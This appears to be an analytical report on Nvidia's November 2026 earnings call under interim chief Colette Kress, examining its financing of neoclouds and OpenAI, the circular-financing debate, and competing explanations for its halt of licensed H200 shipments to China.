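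Pescatore was sympathetic to Kress. He described the call as an "unusually unforgiving debut" and thought her command of the business and her handling of hard questions would be a better test than her delivery. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion thought Nvidia had shown that "the AI story can be bigger than Jensen Huang". Kerravala was convinced that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans, which extend to new chip generations in 2027 and 2028, but he did not think it had shown who would decide what came after them.

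That is a fair reading, because Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, so the loss of a founder with strong technical judgment would show up slowly, if at all, and not in one quarter's call. How Nvidia used its money to support its customers was the area where Kress's own judgment could make a difference within months. On the call, which she ended with the words "We've got this", she promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital".

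### How Nvidia supports its customers

Neoclouds are companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, that rent out AI computing and are newer and smaller than the big cloud providers. Many are heavily in debt. They have become important to Nvidia, which in August expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of data-center capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

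These companies have difficulty raising money. They must pay for land, electricity, a building and chips long before a data center earns rent, and lenders usually want a long contract with a financially strong tenant before they lend. A young neocloud may have many interested customers but no such contract. Nvidia helps in several ways.

Nvidia buys shares in neoclouds and other companies. At the end of July, it had $99 billion of equity investments and had promised to make another $25 billion. Nearly $50 billion had gone to the leading AI laboratories.

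Nvidia also promises to rent computing capacity that a neocloud cannot sell to anyone else, under contracts it calls AI cloud agreements, which usually last six years. For example, a neocloud might hope to earn $1 billion a year from a new data center, and Nvidia might commit to 40% of the capacity, worth $400 million a year. A bank can then count on the neocloud receiving $400 million a year if the project is completed. If the neocloud finds customers for the whole data center, Nvidia pays nothing and may receive a share of the revenue. If it finds none, Nvidia owes $400 million a year for computing it may not need. In either case, the neocloud has bought Nvidia's chips. "We get paid twice," Kress said of the arrangement in August, meaning once for the hardware and again from the rent.

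Nvidia's third method is to guarantee leases. If a company cannot pay the rent on its data center, Nvidia pays the landlord some of what the company owes. The total Nvidia might have to pay under such guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in the third quarter to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

Most of that sum, up to $105 billion, covers OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rather than neoclouds. OpenAI is to rent a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, and Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee only certain lease and power payments. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimated that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The guarantee shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent and ends early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit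 rating.

This one deal is so large that totals for "neocloud" support are easy to misread. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published in October, gave a total that is hard to reach from Nvidia's published figures without including the guarantee for OpenAI. It also compared Nvidia to a central bank for firms that widen the market for its chips. The comparison is apt in one respect, because Nvidia was also helping companies that other investors had turned away. Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*, relayed a report that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud, after its stock-market flotation failed.

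### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because money or credit from Nvidia comes back to it as revenue. Nvidia invests in a neocloud or guarantees its rent, a bank lends the neocloud money because of that support, and the neocloud spends much of the loan on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports the sale, its shares rise, and it has more to invest.

Manufacturers such as aircraft and car makers routinely help customers pay. One objection in Nvidia's case is that investors cannot tell how much demand would exist without the help. Another is that the risks to Nvidia would materialize at about the same time. If people wanted less AI computing than expected, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in AI companies would lose value, and neoclouds with empty data centers would call on its commitments.

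The investor Tunguz (2026) made a detailed version of the case after the August results. He pointed out that sales to the largest cloud companies had grown by only 13% in the quarter, and sales to all other data-center customers by 25%. He argued that Nvidia was funding those other buyers by giving customers longer to pay and building up $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and investments. Nvidia's average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60.

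Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia attributed the slower payments to large orders from "investment-grade" customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, and few neoclouds qualify. Nearly half of the $581 billion consists of Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers. Those orders are a risk if demand falls, but they do not finance any customer. The growth figures are more persuasive because they show Nvidia was relying increasingly on buyers with less money of their own.

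Kress had answered the criticism in August, before she took over. She told analysts that some people would call the support circular, but that Nvidia disagreed. She argued that AI laboratories had more demand than they could serve and lacked only the credit history to borrow for construction. She added that outside lenders still examined every deal, and that if a customer failed, another could use Nvidia's equipment. Morningstar welcomed both the disclosures and the reasons for them in *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*.

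The argument about reusing the equipment works when a single customer fails through bad management. It does not help much if demand falls across the industry, which is what worries the critics, because there would be no other customer to take the equipment. Nvidia could probably survive such a fall. The full $118 billion is less than two quarters' profit at the current rate, and the payments on the Ohio campus would be spread over 20 years. The larger danger is to future sales. Kress said in August that the AI laboratories receiving financial support would account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. On the November forecast, that would be about $185 billion.

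### "Did we change anything? No"

After Huang left, investors had the opposite worry, that Nvidia might stop supporting neoclouds. Huang had championed the deals, while Kress had a reputation for resisting the riskier ones. Technopolis News cited reports that she had cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. Hinchliffe relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had belittled Kress at a meeting that summer, calling her a "reporting CFO" who was not qualified to advise him on the hardest decisions. Kress had also reportedly clashed with his daughter Madison and his son-in-law Nico Caprez, who was influential in Nvidia's dealmaking.

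Kress's written commentary, published with the results, seemed at first to confirm the worry. In it, Nvidia said its neocloud commitments would take effect only once a partner had secured its financing and its computing capacity was operating. If that did not happen in time, Nvidia could reduce or cancel them. The total had also fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion.

An analyst asked whether this was a new policy. "Is it new? No. Did we change anything? No," Kress replied, according to AsiaOne. She said investors had been asking how the commitments worked and that Nvidia had wanted to make it clear.

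Nvidia's earlier filings support her on the guarantees. Nvidia had published strict conditions on the OpenAI guarantee in August, although Technopolis News wrote that the conditions had not been public before. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* said the guarantee would take effect in phases as data centers became ready for service, starting in fiscal 2029. A data center that is ready for service already has its land, power and financing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by that date, but this means little because the largest one had not yet begun.

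The evidence on the neocloud commitments is less clear. Nvidia introduced these agreements only in the second quarter of fiscal 2027. It had rented computing from cloud companies before that, but for its own research and cloud service. Its commentary of a year earlier, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, listed $26.0 billion of those contracts. In its August 10-Q, Nvidia described the new agreements at some length, saying that neoclouds could stop supplying it whenever they found customers who would pay more, and that its commitments fell as others used the capacity. It did not mention any requirement to secure financing first, or any right to cancel if a project was late.

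So the wording was new, though the contract terms may not have been. The contracts are not public, so the filings cannot prove that Kress was right, but there are good reasons to believe her. Nvidia was unlikely to owe rent on computers that were not yet running. Its August table of future payments showed nothing due on these agreements before fiscal 2028, which fits commitments that begin when a data center opens. Kress had also said in August that outside lenders would judge each deal on its merits. And if Nvidia had rewritten contracts worth tens of billions of dollars in the five days after Huang's resignation, its partners would probably have objected publicly.

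Nvidia's commitment helps a neocloud to borrow, even though it takes effect only after the neocloud has borrowed, because the bank lends knowing that Nvidia will start to pay once the data center works. The bank and the neocloud carry the risk that the data center is never finished. Anyone who had assumed that Nvidia was also covering that risk would have found the November commentary unwelcome, even if no contract had changed.

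The fall from $36 billion to $32 billion is weak evidence of a retreat. In Nvidia's accounts, the $36 billion was the most it might have to spend on unsold computing and was separate from its shareholdings, though some press reports called these sums investments. The total falls when a neocloud finds other customers, which is good news for Nvidia. It would also fall if Nvidia cancelled an agreement, and the totals alone do not show which happened. Over the same three months, Nvidia's guarantees grew by more than twice as much as these commitments shrank.

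Kress suggested that Nvidia would be more selective in future, telling analysts that it was "taking a very strong look" at the types of companies it wanted to help. Technopolis News took this as a sign that the freewheeling deals of the Huang period might be ending, but Nvidia had already promised in August, under Huang, to support "select customers" and concentrate on "exceptional sites". Her remark concerned future deals, so it was consistent with her statement that the existing terms had not changed. Eleven days in the job was too short a time to judge whether she would have turned down deals that Huang would have accepted.

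### The share price

Nvidia's shares rose more than 2% in after-hours trading following the results, Oreskovic reported at 4:38 p.m. in New York, shortly before the call. Reports published after the call put the gain at more than 4%. The timing suggests that investors liked the figures and that nothing Kress or Jones then said put them off, including Jones's refusal to bring back Huang.

The gain made up for little of the shares' fall of more than 36% over the previous month. A share that cost $100 in mid-October was worth about $64 before the results, and a 4% rise would take it to less than $67.

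Huang's conduct cannot account for all of that fall. Reuters put the loss in market value since the revelations about him at more than $700 billion. For a company still worth more than $3 trillion, a 36% fall means a loss of at least $1.7 trillion, so more than half of the loss must have had another cause or happened earlier in the month. The wider market was also falling. International Business Times reported a drop of nearly 860 points in the Dow Jones index, an average of the share prices of 30 large American companies, as a selloff deepened ahead of Nvidia's results.

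A rise or fall in the share price over the following days would have been poor evidence of what investors thought of Kress, because it could have reflected their views on other news. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, was due to list its shares on 19 November, and Behan described the week as "a referendum on AI". Huang had also said, hours before the call, that he would be "honored" to return.

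## What Nvidia said about stopping shipments to China

Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products in China in the third quarter, but its guidance included no further sales of them there. "We are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China," she said. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne.

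### Shipping and selling

Several news outlets changed her meaning slightly. The headline of CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) puts the halt in the future, although the article begins with Kress's statement that Nvidia "has stopped shipping" the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, has "selling" in the headline but "no longer shipping" in the text. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) translates her sentence into Chinese as Nvidia "will no longer ship" the products. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) changed her meaning the most, reporting that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China and was choosing to abandon a business Huang had defended for years.

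Kress used the present tense to describe how things stood on 17 November, whereas "will stop selling" implies a decision about the future. She gave no date for the last shipment. The third quarter had ended 23 days before the call, and the last licensed chips could have left before or after the quarter's end, under either Huang or Kress.

Nvidia could stop shipping chips to China and still have Chinese orders on its books, because chip makers often agree to sales months before they deliver.

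The statement covered only "licensed Hopper" products, meaning the H200 and the weaker H20. It did not cover gaming graphics cards or the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Those rented chips may matter more to Nvidia than the H200 ever did. Technopolis News reported that unnamed critics traced as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. The figure is hard to check, but even if the true share were much lower, most of Nvidia's business with Chinese users would be outside the halt.

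### A pause, a decision or a lost license

Kress said that shipments to China had stopped and that Nvidia had left China out of its forecast. She did not say outright whether the halt was temporary or permanent, or whether Nvidia had lost its export licenses.

Reuters paraphrased Kress as saying there were no current plans for further shipments. If the paraphrase is close to her words, "current" suggests a pause, because a company that had given up the market for good would have no reason to include it. But this is weak evidence, since companies often use such wording to keep their options open.

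Kress did not announce a decision to end sales. Her statement would be true if Nvidia had chosen to stop, if its customers could not take delivery, or if it had filled all its orders. Caixin's interpretation, which may be right, was that the new management was clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been.

Nothing Kress said indicated that Nvidia had lost its licenses. She still described the products as licensed, and Bloomberg's report contrasted the halt with the US government's approval of the sales. Nvidia had also been much more explicit when licensing rules did stop its sales. In its results for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported that the government had told it on 9 April that the H20 needed a license. It also reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

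The comparison has limits. H20 sales made up about 10% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, so the company could hardly have kept quiet about losing them. Its sales to China in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 mattered far less. Nvidia had also delayed its 10-Q, where it would normally report a change in its licenses.

Kress had been more forthcoming a year earlier, when she was finance chief. On the call of 19 November 2025, she said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in China and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition there, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). If weak orders were the cause of the halt, she could have given a similar explanation in November 2026, although the investigation into Huang's ties to China gave her more reason to say little. Jones told investors that "national security dynamics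 are making major changes in our marketplace", which is too general to explain the halt.

### The guidance had left out China before

In its written outlook for the fourth quarter, which TechPowerUp reprinted, Nvidia says only that it is "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". It does not mention a halt. "Compute" here means processors and the systems built around them, not networking equipment.

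Nvidia had used the same sentence in its February 2026 forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. It used the sentence again in its August forecast for the third quarter, but the sales that followed were very different.

| Forecast issued | Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Revenue forecast | Licensed sales to China that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First | $78.0 billion | No H200s shipped |
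| August 2026 | Third | $108.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | Fourth | $130.0 billion | Quarter ends 31 January 2027 |

Nvidia left chip sales to China out of its forecast, a sensible precaution because they needed the consent of two governments and either could withdraw it at short notice. In August, Stan understandably took the forecast to mean that investors should expect nothing from the shipments that had just begun, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of the chips in a single quarter.

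Investors could therefore learn very little from the guidance about whether Nvidia would ship to China in the fourth quarter. Without the other half of Kress's sentence, they would have known no more about China than they did in August.

### How much Nvidia stood to lose

The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. At the same weekly rate, the longer fourth quarter would have brought in about $2.6 billion. Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast is $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion, so an investor could not tell from the final revenue figure alone whether the Chinese sales had continued.

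In August Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%. The Chinese sales were larger than that margin of about $2.2 billion, and they made up almost a third of the $7.8 billion by which revenue beat the midpoint of the forecast.

Nvidia's sales to China had also been growing quickly. Caixin noted that Under Secretary Kessler disclosed in mid-July that deliveries to China had begun but were very limited. Sales in the quarter that ended later that month were under $890 million. In the third quarter they at least doubled, and probably nearly tripled or more. If they had stayed at $2.4 billion a quarter, they would have totaled $9.6 billion over a year, or about 1.3% of the revenue that Nvidia's forecast implied for fiscal 2028.

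The effect on profit was probably smaller still, because Nvidia could not pass the 25% tariff on to its Chinese customers. If an H200 cost 25% of its selling price to make, in line with Nvidia's average gross margin, and the tariff took another 25%, Nvidia would have kept about $1.2 billion of the $2.4 billion. Its total gross profit for the quarter was about $87 billion.

Kress suggested that unmet demand for newer chips such as Vera Rubin would protect Nvidia's overall revenue, according to Technopolis News. This is plausible because Nvidia could not make enough systems for its other customers. But it does not address Huang's concern that Nvidia would lose Chinese developers to rival chips in the long term.

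A new American rule threatened much more revenue than the halt did. On 16 November, the day before the call, the US government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, Technopolis News reported. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what licensed sales would bring in over a full year at the third-quarter rate.

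### The tariff revenue at stake

The US government also stood to lose money. If all the chips behind the $2.4 billion passed through the United States, and importers declared them at the price Chinese customers paid, the 25% tariff came to $600 million.

That is probably close to the most those sales could have produced, because the declared value may have been well below the final price. If importers declared the chips at roughly what they cost to make, again assumed to be 25% of the selling price, the tariff came to about $150 million. The halt would then cost the government between $150 million and $600 million per quarter, assuming sales would have continued at the same rate.

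The timing is also uncertain. Importers owe the tariff when the chips enter the United States, which may be months before Nvidia records the sale, so the government could have collected the tariff on chips that never reached a Chinese data center.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The halt is harder to interpret because the 600,000 H200s awaiting Beijing's approval in Hong Kong are difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures.

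By 25 October, Nvidia had recorded less than $3.3 billion in total H200 sales to China. For 600,000 chips, that would be less than $5,500 each, and an H200 sells for several times as much. The figures fit the known deliveries much better. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, $2.4 billion would be $24,000 a chip, which is a believable price.

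At an assumed $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales that Kress reported. So either the figure for chips in Hong Kong is too high, or Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales to China. They might still have belonged to Nvidia or its suppliers, or Nvidia might have sold them to server makers or distributors based elsewhere.

The chips had already left the United States, whoever owned them. They lacked Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and if Beijing gave it, a halt in new shipments would not by itself keep them out. Chinese companies could then receive six times the 100,000 H200s in the example of ten buyers with 10,000 each. It is unclear from Kress's sentence whether Nvidia would have counted a delivery from Hong Kong to the mainland as "shipping" to China.

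### Orders, stock and licenses

Kress's sentence also leaves open what would happen to orders that Nvidia had accepted but not delivered. The phrase "no longer shipping" is consistent with either cancelling them or filling them later.

Nvidia's gross margin gives better evidence about inventory. It fell to 60.5% in the quarter of the $4.5 billion H20 charge. There was no similar drop in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, when the margin was 74.8%.

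Nvidia also did not seem to expect a large write-off in the fourth quarter. Its gross-margin forecast of 71% to 72% had not changed since August. On revenue of $130 billion, another charge of $4.5 billion would lower the margin by about 3.5 percentage points. The forecast range could have allowed for a charge of a few hundred million dollars, but probably not one of $4.5 billion.

This suggests that Nvidia did not own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or that it expected to sell them. The H200 would be easier to sell elsewhere than the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China and few others wanted, because customers in the United States and other countries use the same H200. But it was an old product, and Nvidia had already taken a smaller charge on H200 stock earlier in the year.

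US export licenses are normally valid for four years, even if the holder stops using them, although the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke them sooner. Unless it did so, or had set shorter terms for the H200, Nvidia could resume shipments to its approved customers without a change in US policy.

### The effect on Chinese buyers and the two governments

The approved Chinese companies lost little at first because Beijing had already kept most of the chips from them. A company that had obtained 10,000 H200s had received a tenth of the reported limit of 100,000. The halt would affect them more later, because their need for AI computing was growing and they would have to meet more of it with Chinese chips or by renting American ones abroad.

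The American rule of 16 November was also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Technopolis News that Chinese developers may have trained leading models on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips in data centers outside China. Those data centers would now have to certify that they had no Chinese customers. Chinese companies thus faced losing two sources of Nvidia chips within two days, and renting abroad was probably the more valuable one.

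The halt suited Beijing's policy of reducing China's dependence on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. But the government also lost some control over the supply of chips. While Nvidia was shipping, Chinese officials could let in more chips whenever their own industry fell short. After the halt, they could do so only until the stock in Hong Kong ran out, and would then need Nvidia to resume shipments.

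The halt did not change US law. The January licensing rule and the tariff remained in place, and AMD could still apply to sell its MI325X under the same terms. But Nvidia was the arrangement's main user, and Reuters judged that its withdrawal raised doubts about the future of what Trump and Xi had negotiated. Opponents of the sales had got what they wanted, at least temporarily, without passing a bill. Huang had taken the opposite view in April, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

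The argument over export controls continued after the halt. On 30 November, the Associated Press reported that the scandal around Huang was stirring debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China (*How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, PBS News, 2026). Much of the concern was about smuggling, but the halt applied only to chips Nvidia exported legally.

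## Whether the change of chief executive explains the halt

Huang resigned on 12 November and Kress announced the halt on 17 November, so some news outlets understandably linked the two. Technopolis News put "after Huang's exit" in its headline, and Caixin read the halt as a sign of more cautious management. This explanation rests on three premises: Huang was the main advocate of selling to China, the halt came to light five days after he left, and nothing else is enough to explain it. If all three hold, Nvidia probably stopped the shipments because Huang had left.

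### Huang's part in the China business

There is good evidence that Huang was the main advocate of the sales. AsiaOne reported that he lobbied for months before the US government eased its licensing policy in January, and Technopolis News credited him and Trump with brokering the arrangement. No one else at Nvidia had argued for the sales so often or so publicly.

Huang's advocacy mattered most for getting permission, which remained in place after he left. To keep shipping, Nvidia needed licenses, willing buyers and Beijing's consent, none of which depended on who was chief executive. His departure could have ended the shipments only if the people who took over were less willing to sell than he was.

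Little in Kress's record suggests that the change of chief executive explains the halt. She argued in 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, and her reported clashes with Huang were about financing customers, not about China. On the August earnings call, she told investors about the first H200 shipments and described them as "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning that they had lower margins than Nvidia's average (Nvidia). That might have made her less reluctant to lose the business, but she did not suggest ending it, and sales at least doubled in the following quarter.

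Kress may have been more cautious as interim chief executive than she had been as finance chief. Someone running a company for a few months, during a scandal about China, has good reason to avoid risks that its founder would have taken. But having that reason is not evidence that she acted on it.

### When the shipments stopped

Kress gave no date for the last shipment, but her statements place it between 26 August and 17 November. On the first date she spoke of "current Hopper shipments", so deliveries were still under way, and by the second they had stopped. Huang was in charge for the first 78 of those 83 days.

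The five-day gap is much weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia usually discusses its China sales when it reports its results, and had little reason to make a separate announcement about a business worth 2% of its revenue. Even if the shipments had ended in September, investors would probably not have learned of it until 17 November.

The fourth-quarter forecast does not narrow the range, because Nvidia also left China out of its August forecast, when it was shipping H200s there.

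The Reuters report from early November about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is a better clue. Chinese officials had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so even before Huang resigned, Nvidia had a reason to stop sending chips. The report does not show that Nvidia had already stopped.

The decision is even harder to date. Nvidia can hold back a finished chip within a day, so Kress could have ended the shipments in her first week. A decision to stop making H200s for China would have come much earlier, because TSMC needs months to manufacture and package a chip. There may also have been no decision, if Nvidia had delivered everything its customers could take.

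### The US rules of 16 November

The most obvious alternative explanation is the export rule that the US government released the day before the call. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) treated US approval as still in place, but Technopolis News mentioned the new rule, along with Huang's departure, as part of the background to the halt.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds two main license requirements. The first requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies remote access to a significant amount of computing power. It applies to remote access by companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and by their subsidiaries elsewhere. The second covers exports of advanced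 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would divert them. Companies based in the United States are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

Officials are to review applications for remote access case by case, as they have done for H200 sales since January, although early reports described the restriction as a ban. The restriction does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

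Whether the rule covers licensed H200 sales depends on the words "wherever located". On a plain reading, they include data centers inside China, though most discussion was about those outside it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, a measure the January rule also uses. Each H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A company that put 10,000 in one data center and used them all for Chinese customers would reach about 13 times the threshold.

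So the rule could well apply to the large Chinese companies that had bought H200s. But sales to them already required a license, and the bureau called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". For these buyers, the rule adds at most a second reason for requiring a license, with the same kind of review. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the rule, and none of them cancels an existing license or reverses the January policy on the H200.

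The dates do not fit a legal prohibition either. The rule took effect on 19 November, two days after Kress said the shipments were over, and it gave some shipments already on their way another 30 days. Nvidia's lawyers may have wanted to check that its existing licenses met the new requirement before more chips left. That could justify a pause of a few weeks, but Kress did not give the rule as a reason.

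The rule may have had an indirect effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Nvidia had far more revenue at stake from such data centers than from licensed H200 sales, and would need the bureau's goodwill when customers applied for licenses. Giving up the H200 sales, which were small and unpopular, might have seemed an easy way to earn that goodwill, though no one has reported that Nvidia reasoned this way.

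The government can also restrict one company's exports without publishing a rule, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. A private instruction about the H200 would fully explain both the halt and why Kress said so little. There is no evidence of such an instruction, and Nvidia would probably have to disclose it in its delayed 10-Q if it mattered to investors.

### The smuggling inquiries

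Nvidia also faced pressure from government inquiries into smuggling. Besides the FBI's interest in Huang and the House Republicans' requests, House Democrats were seeking records about the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Lawmakers were examining whether US officials had mishandled that case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

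None of this made licensed sales illegal. Ending those sales would do nothing to stop smugglers and could help them, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip legally may pay more for a smuggled one.

The inquiries could still have made Nvidia reluctant to ship. The January rule requires certifications about Chinese buyers, and the executives who had signed them would not want to learn during a congressional inquiry that a buyer had broken its promises. The more closely Congress and the FBI looked at how Nvidia's chips reached China, the more a single diverted shipment could harm the company.

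But the timing weakens this explanation too. The New York Times reported the Megaspeed investigation in October 2025, four months before Nvidia received its first H200 license, and Nvidia went on to sell billions of dollars' worth of the chips. The EconoTimes article about the Democrats' request appeared three days after the earnings call. In early November, the smuggling case became a story about Nvidia's chief executive. The inquiries are therefore a convincing cause only together with the scandal.

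### Beijing's limits on purchases

The chips in Hong Kong are the most direct evidence for any of the explanations. Morrison Foerster point out that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Chips that Nvidia had legally sent there had therefore already cleared the American controls. With 600,000 chips in storage, a company would have little reason to send more, regardless of who its chief executive was.

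This explanation does not require that anyone at Nvidia changed their mind, and it relies on a problem that Reuters reported before Huang resigned.

Beijing had discouraged purchases since December 2025, yet Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the third quarter. General reluctance cannot easily explain why sales rose and then stopped. An import quota would explain this better. Chinese officials may have let each large company import a limited number of H200s, and Nvidia may have stopped shipping once it had delivered them. Reuters reported that several companies had each received about 10,000. Companies of different sizes would be unlikely to want the same number, so this looks more like a quota than a measure of demand. However, the figures are round and come from unnamed sources.

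Kress's silence is also hard to explain. Nvidia had named the Chinese government's restrictions in its August filing, and on the August call she cited "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty" as the reason for leaving China out of the forecast. She could have said something similar in November. She may have wanted to avoid discussing Beijing so soon after Huang's resignation. If so, the scandal would at least explain how she presented the halt.

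Despite these objections, Beijing's limits are the most likely reason that shipments stopped, because they are the only obstacle that Reuters described in detail before the change of chief executive.

### Better uses for scarce supply

Nvidia may have preferred to sell to other customers. In August, Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028. Memory was especially scarce, and two H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, use about as much of it as one B300, a newer and more profitable Blackwell chip with 288 gigabytes.

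The older chips were also in demand outside China. According to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an abridged translation of the November call published by the Chinese news agency 财联社, Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price. She also said that every hyperscaler and neocloud Nvidia served was using all of its Nvidia computing capacity. Nvidia could probably have found other buyers for H200s, and sales to large American data centers would not have incurred the 25% tariff. The shortage also made it harder to certify, as the January rule requires, that sales to China would not delay American orders.

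All of this was already true in August, yet Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H200s to China in the quarter that included that month. A memory shortage would lead a company to make fewer H200s, which would explain a gradual decline better than a complete stop. It does not explain why finished chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Kress would also have had no reason to withhold this explanation, because investors would have liked to hear that Nvidia was moving scarce parts to more profitable products.

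### A common cause

Huang's resignation and the halt in shipments may have happened close together because a third event caused both. Similarly, a storm may close a school and cut off the town's electricity on the same morning, without the closure causing the power cut.

On this account, the reports that a suspected Chinese agent had been close to Huang made his position untenable and Nvidia's sales to China much harder to defend. The company needed to distance itself from China and would have stopped shipping chips there even if Huang had kept his job. He might have had to stop sooner than Kress did, since any chip he sent to China would have looked suspicious.

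Several news outlets saw the scandal's influence in Washington that week. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the export rule "the latest sign" of how the Huang affair was influencing the administration. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. CBS News wrote that Nvidia's China sales faced heightened scrutiny after the revelations.

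According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This was unusual, because the bureau normally writes export rules itself. Officials close to the president had evidently taken charge of the subject, and Nvidia would have noticed.

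The rule is weaker evidence of the scandal's influence than these reports suggest. The Wall Street Journal also called it "long-awaited". The administration had said in May 2025 that it would replace the Biden-era rule on AI chips, and Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally expected some of the changes. Officials probably did not draft such a complicated rule in the ten days after the Financial Times reported that Huang's relationship had been romantic, though the scandal may have hastened its release.

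Jones attributed Huang's resignation to personal conduct, and Wired's sources said that the directors cared most about his lack of candor. If so, security concerns were not the main cause of his departure. Different parts of the same revelations may have had different effects. Huang may have lost his job because of his behavior toward his colleagues and the board, while the alleged link to Chinese intelligence made the H200 sales an embarrassment. This explanation fits what is known about both events, but no one has published direct evidence that Nvidia stopped shipping because the sales had become embarrassing.

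Beijing's limits can explain why there was little left to ship, but not why Kress announced a halt. She could have repeated the August wording about the forecast, but she added that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the chips. The scandal explains that addition rather well, because the statement was welcome in Washington and would have lost Nvidia almost no sales if shipments had already all but stopped. A combination of Beijing's limits and the scandal is more plausible than the idea that Kress abandoned a healthy business in her first five days.

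### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies something different about when the shipments ended and what else should have happened.

| Explanation | When shipments would have ended | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Change of chief executive | After 12 November | Plans for more shipments that Kress or the board cancelled |
| Common cause | After the revelations of early November, possibly before Huang resigned | Directors discussing China sales as a security problem |
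| US export rule | Around 16 November | Nvidia seeking new licenses or advice from the bureau |
| Smuggling inquiries | After a new step by investigators | Fresh checks on Chinese buyers |
| Beijing's limits | Once buyers had imported what officials allowed | New shipments after Beijing approves imports |
| Scarce supply | Gradually, as H200 production fell | H200s going to customers elsewhere |

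The date of the last shipment would be the most useful fact. If it left in October, neither Huang's resignation nor the export rule could have caused the halt, and the common-cause account would be much weaker. The US government probably knows the date, because exporters have to report such shipments, but it keeps the individual filings confidential.

AMD is a useful comparison because it did not lose its chief executive, but its MI325X falls under the same licensing policy and tariff as the H200, and its Chinese customers also need Beijing's consent. If AMD was also shipping to China and stopped at about the same time, the cause was probably outside Nvidia. If AMD kept shipping, the cause is more likely to be the scandal or Nvidia's own decisions. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese officials may treat the two companies differently.

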